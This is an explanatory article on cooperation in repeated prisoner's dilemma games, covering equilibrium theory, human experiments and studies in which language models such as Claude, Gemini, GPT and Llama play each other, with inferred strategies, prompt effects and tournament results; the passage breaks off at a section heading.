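# Cooperation and trust in repeated games among language models

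## How repetition makes both trust and distrust stable

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, and each sees what the other did in earlier rounds before choosing again. Economists, biologists and philosophers use such games to study how parties with partly opposed interests manage to cooperate when nobody forces them to. In recent years, researchers have had large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, play these games. Developers are now building agents on these models for commerce, trading and business decisions, where the other side may well be another such agent. The experiments test whether two models that play each other repeatedly come to cooperate steadily or end up in mutual defection. Many of them use one small game or a close variant, and much about that game can be worked out by hand before any model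 plays it.

### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, each in a separate cell, is usually credited to Albert Tucker, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts. Two players choose at the same moment, neither knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. The usual payoffs, in points to the player whose choice stands at the left, are these:

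| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Game theorists write T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Any four numbers with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. Most authors also require 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

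If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more in both cases, so a player who cares only about points doesn't need to guess what the other will do. Two such players get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. A game in which individual gain conflicts with joint gain is called a social dilemma.

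Recent language models behave much as this argument predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in several single-round dilemmas, and all six defected throughout. For models like these to cooperate, the game has to change, and the oldest proposed change is to repeat it.

### How long a future cooperation needs

After each round, the game continues with probability δ, the continuation probability. (Some papers instead give the stopping probability, w = 1 − δ.) The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds at δ = 0.5, four at δ = 0.75, and a hundred at δ = 0.99. The players never know whether the current round is the last.

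They can now make their choices depend on what the partner has done. The harshest way of doing so is grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for ever. A player who faces a grim trigger partner has two courses to compare. Cooperating throughout earns R in every round, and since each further round is less likely by a factor δ, the expected total is R + δR + δ²R + …, which comes to R/(1 − δ). Defecting at once earns T now and P in every later round, T + δP/(1 − δ) in all. Cooperation is at least as good when

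R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. No other strategy can support steady mutual cooperation below this threshold, because no punishment in this game is harsher than permanent defection.

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. It punishes defection less severely than grim trigger, so it needs a higher δ to sustain cooperation. A player facing tit-for-tat can defect, cooperate through one round of punishment, and then defect again, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Over each pair of rounds this cycle earns T + δS, while steady cooperation earns R + δR, so cooperation holds only if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 with these payoffs. At δ = 0.6, two grim trigger players are therefore in equilibrium and two tit-for-tat players are not, although an observer would see both pairs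 cooperate in every round.

### Two stable outcomes in the same game

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game at every continuation probability δ, because a player who cooperates with a partner who always defects loses a point in the current round and gains nothing later. The folk theorem holds that sufficiently patient players can also sustain any feasible average payoff that gives each of them more than mutual defection would. These results identify which outcomes can last, but they don't predict which one will occur.

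A stripped-down version shows what the choice turns on. Let each player pick, before the first round, either grim trigger or always defecting, and let δ be 0.75, so that both expect four rounds. The expected totals are:

| | The other plays grim trigger | The other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 12 | 3 |
| Always defect | 8 | 4 |

Two grim trigger players earn 3 points in each of four rounds, or 12 in all. A player who always defects against a grim trigger partner gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the three further rounds it can expect, or 8 in all, so grim trigger is the better reply to grim trigger. Against a partner who always defects, always defecting is better, earning 4 points to grim trigger's 3. Both matched pairs are therefore stable. The first is a high-trust equilibrium, in which both players keep cooperating because each expects the other to cooperate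 and to answer a defection. The second is a low-trust equilibrium, in which both keep defecting because neither gains by cooperating alone.

Which equilibrium a pair reaches depends on what each player expects. If the partner plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects, grim trigger earns 12p + 3(1 − p) on average and always defecting earns 8p + 4(1 − p), so a player should cooperate when p is above 0.2. If the expected future is shortened to δ = 0.6, or two and a half rounds, grim trigger earns 7.5 against a grim trigger partner and 1.5 against one who always defects. Always defecting earns 6.5 and 2.5, and the break-even point rises to 0.5. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in both games, but a player who puts the chance of a grim trigger partner at 30% should cooperate only in the longer one.

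The same calculation works for any δ. Trying cooperation with a partner who always defects loses P − S, which is 1 point. Trying it with a grim trigger partner earns 2δ/(1 − δ) − 2 points more than defecting.

| Continuation probability δ | Expected rounds | Gain if the other plays grim trigger | Loss if the other always defects | Least chance of grim trigger at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
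| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 16 | 1 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 196 | 1 | 0.5% |

Economists call cooperation risk-dominant when it is the better choice against a partner equally likely to play either strategy. With these payoffs, that requires δ of at least 0.6. In the last row, where the game has a 1% chance of stopping after each round, cooperation is the better choice for almost any player who is not certain the partner will defect. Cooperating there therefore shows very little about how trusting a model is.

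### When everyone knows the last round

Many experiments announce a fixed number of rounds, which changes what theory predicts. In the last of ten rounds, there is no future left to protect, so both players defect as they would in a single round. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, so cooperating then cannot earn cooperation in the tenth, and they defect then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round and predicts defection in all ten. It would predict the same for a thousand rounds, and the players don't need to know the exact number as long as both know an upper limit and know that the other knows it.

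In long games of fixed length, however, people behave much as they do in games of uncertain length until the last few rounds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Part of the trouble with backward induction is its odd assumption that, after eight rounds of mutual cooperation, each player still believes the other reasons that way, although a player who did would never have cooperated.

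Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) based a theorem on that weak point in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. In their model, the first player thinks there is a small probability, ε, that the second can only play tit-for-tat. The second is in fact an ordinary self-interested player. If it defects after its partner has just cooperated, it reveals this, and by backward induction both players defect in every remaining round. As long as it imitates tit-for-tat, the first player can't tell the difference and has good reason to cooperate, since the second may have to reciprocate. The second player therefore keeps up the imitation until the end is close. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on ε and the payoffs but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game both players cooperate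 in nearly every round.

They also showed that the doubt can be indirect. Even if the first player knows that the second is not a tit-for-tat player, both have reason to keep acting as if the second might be one, as long as the second is not sure that the first knows.

The theorem guarantees little cooperation in short games. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula from Kreps and colleagues rules out defection while more than 3 + 6/ε rounds remain, where ε is the probability a player gives to the other playing tit-for-tat. This threshold is 63 rounds if ε is 10% and 603 if it is 1%. In a ten-round game, the formula guarantees cooperation at the start only if ε is above 86%. The result also holds only in equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for the players. Kreps and colleagues note that the bounds are loose, so reputation may well sustain more cooperation in practice. Andreoni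 and Miller tested the model on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged that it predicted their behavior well. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is also enough to make cooperation possible.

Reputation cannot explain cooperation in the last round, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever one believes about the partner. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, had five models play each other, and copies of themselves, for exactly ten announced rounds. GPT-5 cooperated until the tenth round and then defected. The other four (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) cooperated in all ten. None of the five showed signs of backward induction, and managing a reputation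 does not explain why four of them cooperated in the last round.

### The named strategies

A few strategies recur throughout this literature. Most are memory-one strategies, which set the probability of cooperating based only on the outcome of the previous round. Five numbers fully describe such a strategy: the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. In the table, each outcome lists the player's own last move before the partner's, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

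| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

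Grim trigger needs a memory of only one round, because a player that has begun to defect sees its own defection in the previous round and keeps defecting. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its previous move if the payoff was 5 or 3 and switches if it was 1 or 0. Forgiver answers exploitation with a single defection and otherwise cooperates. Tit-for-two-tats needs a slightly longer memory, because it defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row.

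The forgiving rules exist because players make mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players occasionally make the wrong move by accident, one slip sets off a long chain of alternating retaliation. In a long game their average falls to 2.25 points a round, the same as if both tossed coins to choose their moves. Generous tit-for-tat breaks the chain by leaving a share q of defections unpunished. The largest safe q depends on the payoffs. The encyclopedia quotes a formula by Per Molander that gives one third for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, though the encyclopedia's own text gives 25%.

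Win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver both return to cooperation after retaliating, which lets a player who always defects exploit them. Against either rule, that player gets 5, then 1 while the partner retaliates, then 5 again when the partner returns to cooperation. The average of 5 and 1 is 3, the same as mutual cooperation earns, but because the 5 comes first, defecting earns more if there is any chance that the game will stop. Two players using either rule may cooperate for as long as the game lasts, but they are not in equilibrium at any δ below 1.

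### What people do when the future gets longer

Economists have tested most of this theory on people, usually students playing for money against anonymous partners. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the raw data of 15 papers: 2,415 participants, 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability, and 157,170 choices. (One or both of them had co-authored 40% of the papers, but the main results survive without those.)

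A longer expected future brings more cooperation once people have had practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a statistical model to predict first-round cooperation in a game with slightly less temptation to defect than the one described here. Raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases the predicted rate from 49% to 62% in people's first repeated game, and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth. Experience seems to teach people to defect where the future is short and to cooperate where it is long. Their earlier paper, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had already found the first of these effects: where no equilibrium supports cooperation, it falls to a low level with experience.

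The equilibrium condition alone still predicts cooperation rather poorly. By the seventh game, people cooperated in 49% of first rounds where mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, against 14% where it was not, but the 49% averages over very different treatments. In one, with δ = 0.875 and mild temptation, cooperation was very high. In another, with δ = 0.75 and a severe loss for anyone who cooperated alone, hardly anyone cooperated, although an equilibrium supported it. The two treatments had very different belief thresholds. By Dal Bó and Fréchette's formula, the partner needed to be only about 5% likely to play grim trigger for cooperation to be worthwhile in the first treatment, and 80% likely in the second. Cooperation rates were high only where the threshold was low.

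People's expectations also depended on luck in their previous game. People whose last partner had opened with cooperation were 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game by cooperating, which was usually with a different partner. They were also six points more likely to do so if the previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of five.

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed length equal to the random games' expected length, and people cooperated significantly more in the random ones. When the length is fixed, cooperation usually collapses near the end. Always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together account for most of the play in 15 of the 17 treatments for which the survey reports estimates. Win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy popular in computer simulations, never had a sizeable share.

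### How a language model takes part

A language model plays by reading and writing text. The experimenter's program sends it a prompt with the rules, the payoffs and some record of the game so far, and the model replies with a move. The program then collects the other player's move, calculates the points, and includes the move and the points in the next prompt.

Pal and colleagues use typical, plainly worded prompts. They tell the model that it is interacting with "another agent" over several rounds, and that each will choose L or R without knowing the other's choice. They list the four payoffs in words and add that the final reward is the total number of points. They then give a record of play, such as both agents' moves and scores from the previous round, and ask the model to choose. The prompts end with "Give only the character as output. Give no explanation." They leave out the words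 "cooperate", "defect" and "prisoner's dilemma" because a model will have seen the game under those names in the published literature it was trained on.

Each element of the theory becomes a line of text in such a prompt. To set the continuation probability, experimenters write that the interaction ends after each round with probability w. To set a known horizon, they write that the interaction lasts 10 rounds. Changing this to "at least 10 rounds" removes the fixed end from which backward induction starts. Tewolde and colleagues instead toss a biased coin after every round to decide whether the game continues. Experimenters also choose the temperature, which controls how much chance affects a reply. Pal and colleagues set it to zero for four of their models and had the fifth, GPT-5, reason at high effort before answering.

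A model's memory of a game is also limited to what the prompt contains. The programming interfaces that experimenters use generally keep nothing from one call to the next, so a model given only the previous round is a memory-one player, even if it could have used a longer record. In their ten-round games, Pal and colleagues included every earlier move in the prompt. The model's internal parameters don't change between games, so it starts each new game with no record of the last unless the experimenter supplies one.

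This makes models hard to compare with either experienced or first-time human players. The striking human results come from people playing their seventh or fifteenth game, who have experience of short and long games. A model in a fresh conversation lacks that experience, like a first-time player, and first-time players respond only weakly to δ. But unlike many first-time players, the model may have been trained on Axelrod's work on repeated games.

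### Equilibrium and disposition

An equilibrium is a property of two or more players together with the payoffs and the continuation probability. A single model has a disposition, which is the way it responds to each situation it might meet. For a memory-one player, the disposition consists of the five numbers in the table of strategies. Studies of language models often measure the cooperation rate instead, which is the share of a player's moves that are cooperative over a stated set of games and opponents.

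The cooperation rate alone is not enough to identify a player's disposition or to establish that play is in equilibrium. A grim trigger player cooperates in all ten rounds with a tit-for-tat partner but only in the first of ten with a constant defector, so its rate falls from 100% to 10% while its disposition stays the same. Two copies of a model that always cooperate and two copies that play grim trigger both produce full cooperation in every round. Dal Bó and Fréchette point to the same difficulty with people, because if nobody ever defects, nobody learns how anyone would have responded. Only the grim trigger pair can be in equilibrium, since a partner facing unconditional cooperation can switch to defection and collect 5 points a round for the rest of the game. These differences are especially easy to miss in self-play, where a model meets copies of itself. Cross-play between different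 models, or games against fixed programs written to defect, will sometimes reveal them.

Even a small difference in disposition can decide which equilibrium a pair ends up in. Tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat players both practise direct reciprocity, treating a partner as that partner has treated them, and differ only in their opening move. Two tit-for-tat players open by cooperating and cooperate in every round after that, while two suspicious tit-for-tat players open by defecting and never stop. A mixed pair take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points a round.

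## Strategies inferred from a model's answer to each possible situation

Play between two cooperative models reveals few of their dispositions. Pal and colleagues instead described each possible situation to a model and asked for its next move. From the answers, they could calculate how the model would fare against any partner.

### Five questions, fifty times each

The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, with L standing for cooperation and R for defection. One prompt announced the first round. Each of the other four described a fictional previous round in which both players had chosen L, only the partner had chosen R, only the model had chosen R, or both had chosen R. Pal and colleagues sent each prompt to each model 50 times and took the share of L answers as the probability of cooperating. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, answered L 13 times out of 50 when told that only its partner had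 chosen R, which gives a probability of 0.26. The five probabilities together make a memory-one strategy. The table again lists the model's own last move first.

| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest named strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
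| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | Generous tit-for-tat |

All five models always cooperate after mutual cooperation, and only Llama ever cooperates right after being exploited. They differ most after exploiting a partner. Claude and Llama then return to cooperating, Gemini and GPT-4o keep defecting, and GPT-5 does each about half the time. The named strategies describe this behavior only loosely. Gemini's 42% cooperation rate after mutual defection is classified as win-stay, lose-shift here, but as grim trigger in a later experiment.

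A separate prompt described a single round with no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected all 50 times, so their cooperation in the repeated game depends on there being future rounds. Gemini cooperated 8 times and Llama all 50. Llama's result is hard to interpret because L, the cooperative option, comes first in every prompt. A habit of picking the first option would look like cooperation here, although Llama does answer R in other situations.

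### Partners and rivals

Pal and colleagues classify each strategy by what it earns. They call a strategy a Nash equilibrium if no opponent earns more against it than a copy of it does. Testing for this takes only 32 comparisons, because if any opponent can earn more than the copy, so can one of the 32 deterministic memory-one strategies. A partner is a Nash equilibrium strategy that also cooperates fully with its copy. A rival never earns less than its opponent. Always defecting is a rival strategy, since an opponent can at best earn the same amount. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, describe partners as doing well in large populations and rivals as doing well in head-to-head matches, and they found strategies that are both.

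In an infinitely long game, all five inferred strategies are partners. With a 1% chance of stopping after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's still are. The published probabilities imply that, in a long game, an opponent who always defects averages 3 points a round against Claude's or GPT-5's strategy, 2.7 against Llama's, 2.2 against Gemini's and 1 against GPT-4o's. Mutual cooperation also earns 3, so always defecting against Claude's or GPT-5's strategy pays exactly as well as cooperating. Like Forgiver, these two strategies therefore stop being equilibria as soon as there is any chance of the game ending.

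Gemini's strategy fails the test for a more trivial reason. It opens with a defection 18% of the time, so an opponent that always opens by cooperating scores slightly higher against it than a copy of the strategy does (2.98 points a round versus 2.96). Of a million random memory-one opponents, fewer than 0.01% scored higher against Gemini's strategy than its copy did, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5's strategy and 2% for Claude's.

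### After a single mistake

These classifications assume that nobody makes a mistake. Suppose instead that two copies of one model have been cooperating and one of them defects once by accident. The following result is calculated from the published probabilities; Pal and colleagues do not report it.

If one of two players using GPT-4o's strategy defects, both defect in every later round. If both use Claude's strategy, the one that defected cooperates in the next round while the other retaliates. They then take turns exploiting each other for the rest of the game and average 2.5 points each.

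With Gemini's strategy, the mistake nearly always leads to mutual defection in the next round. Each copy then cooperates with probability 0.42, so both do so together only 18% of the time. In another 49% of cases just one does, and the pair usually falls back into mutual defection. If F is the expected number of rounds until cooperation returns after a one-sided defection, and E the number after a mutual one, then

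F = 1 + 0.02F + 0.98E and E = 1 + 0.487F + 0.336E.

This makes F about 9.5. Cooperation returns in the last of those rounds, after about 8.5 rounds of mutual or one-sided defection. The estimate is rough because the 0.42 comes from 21 of only 50 answers. The published confidence interval for that figure gives a range of 5 to 17 rounds.

Pal and colleagues also ran the experiment with two rounds of history, which takes 21 prompts instead of five. The last column shows the same calculation with those answers.

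| Two copies of | Rounds before cooperation returns | Points the pair loses | Rounds before cooperation returns, with two rounds of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Never returns | 4 a round | Never returns |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never returns | 1 a round | Never returns |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5 | 27 | Never returns |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9 | 4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 2.2 | 6 | 4.7 |

Llama's copies take longer to recover than GPT-5's but lose fewer points, because GPT-5's copies can return to cooperation only through a round of mutual defection.

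With the extra round of history, Gemini now cooperates after mutual defection only if both players had cooperated in the round before, which never happens after a one-sided mistake. Claude's copies still exploit each other in turn, but with a round of mutual defection in between, and their average drops to 1.75 points. Llama's copies resume cooperation at once in 76% of cases and a round later in the others. Yet Llama's two-round strategy is too forgiving to be an equilibrium, while Pal and colleagues classify those of Claude and GPT-4o as partners, so a "partner" in this sense may be unable to restore cooperation after a single mistake.

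Forgiver, the strategy closest to Claude's answers, was named in a study of a different game, in which players take turns and occasionally make errors (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013, *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*). In that game, one retaliation is enough to restore cooperation. The offender moves next, sees that both have defected, and cooperates, and the victim follows. When both players move at once, they keep cooperating in different rounds.

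None of the prompts mentioned that mistakes can happen, and mentioning it might change the answers. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, the older GPT-4 behaved much like grim trigger, but it went back to cooperating when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

### Shorter games and costlier cooperation

Pal and colleagues varied the length of the game by adding one sentence to the prompt that gave a stopping probability w of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. Expecting fewer rounds should make a player less willing to cooperate after a defection. Claude's answers didn't change. Llama switched to grim trigger or something very close to it at every value, including 0.01, where the game lasts 100 rounds on average. The original prompt said only "several rounds", so Llama was probably reacting to the added sentence rather than to a shorter game.

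GPT-5 and Gemini responded more as theory suggests. GPT-5's rate of cooperation after exploiting its partner fell from 86% at w = 0.01 to 18% at w = 0.5, and its rate after mutual defection fell from 100% to 64%. Gemini became less likely to open with cooperation. The size of the drop is unclear because two tables in the supplement give different counts for the same experiment. At w = 0.5, Gemini cooperated in 10 of 50 first rounds according to one table and in 23 according to the other. The counts for GPT-4o after mutual defection also conflict, and neither set shows a steady trend.

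Whether a model adapts its strategy to the length of the game does not determine whether that strategy is an equilibrium. Neither Gemini's nor GPT-5's strategy is an equilibrium at any of the four values of w. Llama's strategy is a partner at all four, but only because it is grim trigger, which happens to be a partner at those values. At w = 0.5, every one of the million random opponents earned more against Claude's strategy than a copy of Claude's strategy did.

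A second set of prompts changed the payoffs to 10 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating alone, 10 + x for defecting alone and x for mutual defection. A player gains x by defecting, whatever the other does. Claude gave Forgiver's answers for every x from 0 to 9. In a long game, a constant defector averages 5 + x points a round against Forgiver, which is more than the 10 from mutual cooperation when x is above 5.

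The other models mostly became less cooperative as x rose. Gemini cooperated in the first round in all 50 trials at x = 0 but in only 5 at x = 9. GPT-4o moved from win-stay, lose-shift to grim trigger, and GPT-5 came close to always defecting at x = 10. Llama's answers are harder to explain. After being exploited, it cooperated in 43 of 50 trials at x = 1, 5 at x = 5, and 47 at x = 10, where mutual cooperation has no higher payoff than mutual defection.

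### One added sentence

Nine more versions of the original prompt each added one sentence. The table gives the closest named strategy, though many matches are approximate.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger |
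| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Think about winning." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger | Grim trigger |
| "Play like a pro." | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
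| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

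An instruction to exploit the other agent should produce defection. The third row is more surprising, because the original prompt already told the models that their reward was their total number of points. When the prompt repeated this as an instruction, Claude and GPT-4o each went from cooperating in all 50 first rounds to cooperating in none, and Gemini went from 41 to none.

The added sentence also lowered the models' scores. Pal and colleagues matched the five resulting strategies against one another and themselves, with a 1% chance of the game ending after each round, and added up each strategy's average points per round across its five pairings. The three that had turned to defection totaled 6.8 points each, and Llama's grim trigger totaled 9.0. Without the added sentence, every model had scored between 14.5 and 15. One added sentence is enough to replace a high-trust outcome with a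 low-trust one when two copies of Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini play each other. In other experiments, the size of the stakes and the language of the prompt also change how models play.

The cooperative sentences can make models too cooperative. "Be a saint" made four models cooperate unconditionally, which any partner can exploit, though Llama still retaliated every time.

### Tournaments between the inferred strategies

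Pal and colleagues calculated similar tournaments for 15 neutral versions of the prompt: the original, the "Play like a pro" version, the four stopping probabilities and the nine payoff settings from x = 1 to x = 9. In the main text, they report that Claude's strategy won 12 of the 15 and never finished below third, and conclude that Forgiver succeeds among language models.

The detailed results in the paper's supplement don't support this. Claude's strategy comes first in seven of the tournaments reported there, including ties. It comes fourth at x = 6 and x = 7, and last at x = 9 and at w = 0.5. Gemini's and GPT-4o's strategies win three tournaments each.

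Claude's strategy also wins only by tiny margins, always less than 0.02 points over the runner-up, and at x = 3 all five strategies tie. In the original setting, GPT-5's strategy beats Claude's by 14.9793 to 14.9792. Claude's strategy can lose by much more. At x = 9, it scores 44.8 and Gemini's scores 56.3. Forgiver thus does well in these tournaments where nearly every strategy cooperates anyway. None of the 15 fields included a strategy that always defects, which is the opponent Forgiver does worst against.

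### Elicited answers and actual play

The study ran two versions of a real game, each played once by all 15 possible pairings of the five models, self-play included. When the game had exactly ten rounds, the only defections were GPT-5's in the last round. When the prompt said "at least 10 rounds", all five models cooperated throughout. Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama therefore always cooperated, and an observer of these 30 games could not have told them apart. Differences appeared when the models were asked about situations that never arose in play. GPT-4o's answers amount to never cooperating again after a defection, while Llama's amount to immediately forgiving a quarter of defections.

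For the same reason, the games could not check most of the answers. No model faced a defection with rounds still to play, so the study does not establish that GPT-4o would hold its grudge in a live game. The prompts about defection also describe the model making a move it never made. Claude's strategy, for example, never defects first, yet one prompt describes it as having just exploited a cooperative partner.

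A small change in how a prompt describes the past can affect a model's answer. Gemini cooperated 21 times in 50 when told that both players had defected in "the previous round", but only 4 times when the prompt called it "the first round" and the new one the second. Fifty calls with identical wording, most of them at temperature zero, therefore measure how repeatable an answer is but not whether it would change if the prompt were reworded.

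The instruction to reply with a single letter makes the answers easy to count but leaves no record of why a model chose them. It may also handicap some models more than others. Pal and colleagues list a high reasoning effort only for GPT-5, so its last-round defections could reflect the extra reasoning as much as anything particular to the model. Experimenters have to supply real defections to find out how models respond to them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) does this by having models play against fixed programs.

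## Twenty-five models in one battery of repeated games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports 51,906 matches in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games, many more models and games than in the five-model experiments. Its author, Felipe Affonso of Oklahoma State University, spent $1,950 on the matches and released the results in April 2026. In the ten games intended as social dilemmas, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that developers' training gives each model a "strategic personality", which can change sharply from one version to the next. The published tables provide stronger evidence for the changes between versions than for the personalities.

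### The prompt and the two designs

Affonso took the structure of the prompt from *Playing repeated games with large language models*. The prompt starts with the rules, which describe the payoffs in words and give the number of rounds ("You will play 10 rounds in total with the same player"). It also numbers the current round, so the last round is always identifiable. The rules are followed by a history of all earlier moves and payoffs, and then by a request to choose between two letters, such as J and F.

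A model that tends to pick one letter, or the option listed first, could look cooperative by accident. To prevent this, Affonso drew the letters for each match at random from six pairs and shuffled the order of the two options in every round. One sentence in the supplement implies that the letter for cooperation could also change from round to round, which would make the history very hard to read, but the rest of the description suggests that it stayed the same within a match. The models could write out their reasoning before choosing, and all ran at temperature 1.

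Four of the ten cooperation games are prisoner's dilemmas. One has the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The "medium" and "harsh" versions raise the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 6 and 7, respectively. Two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3 points a round in the medium version, the same as from steady cooperation, and 3.5 in the harsh version. In these versions, a pair that cooperates half of the time may therefore be doing as well as a pair that always cooperates, or better.

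Three more are public goods games, in which four players choose how many tokens to put into a shared pot. According to the supplement, the game multiplies the pot by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3 and shares it equally. If so, every contribution would leave the group poorer. Affonso probably means that each player gets back that fraction of every token contributed, so contributions would benefit the group. The published table gives only one cooperation rate per model, averaged over all ten games, so readers can't exclude the doubtful games.

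Sixteen of the 25 models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed programs, with five matches planned for each combination of game and opponent. The other nine, all frontier models, played only fixed programs, once each. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 of these programs. Most follow the strategies named earlier, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The others include one that chooses at random and two that do the opposite of the partner's last move.

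Affonso describes the first design as complete, but a complete design would have needed about 54,560 matches, more than the whole dataset contains. The nine frontier models played between 56 and 90 cooperation matches each, so even they did not all face exactly the same opponents.

### The spread in cooperation

The table shows nine of the 25 models. The last column is calculated from the published counts of rounds.

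| Model | Opponents | Cooperation rate | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | Share of earlier rounds in which the partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programs only | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Models and programs | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Programs only | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | Programs only | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 68% |
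| GPT-4o Mini | Models and programs | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | Programs only | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Models and programs | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Models and programs | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Models and programs | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 31% |

The models differed much less in games where the players gain by matching each other's choices, with coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85. Affonso measures the spread by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which is 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for games that test how many steps ahead a player reasons. For cooperation, the paper instead gives the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, 48 to 1. This ratio is so large mainly because GPT-5 Nano's rate is close to zero. The coefficient of variation for the 25 cooperation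 rates works out at about 0.5, which is still much higher than for coordination. However, coordination rates have less room to differ, because two players choosing at random between two options would already match half of the time.

Extended reasoning made little difference to how often the models cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.3% of rounds with its thinking mode on and 39.8% with it off. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 26.5% with thinking on and 28.5% with it off.

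### How the choice of partners changes the rate

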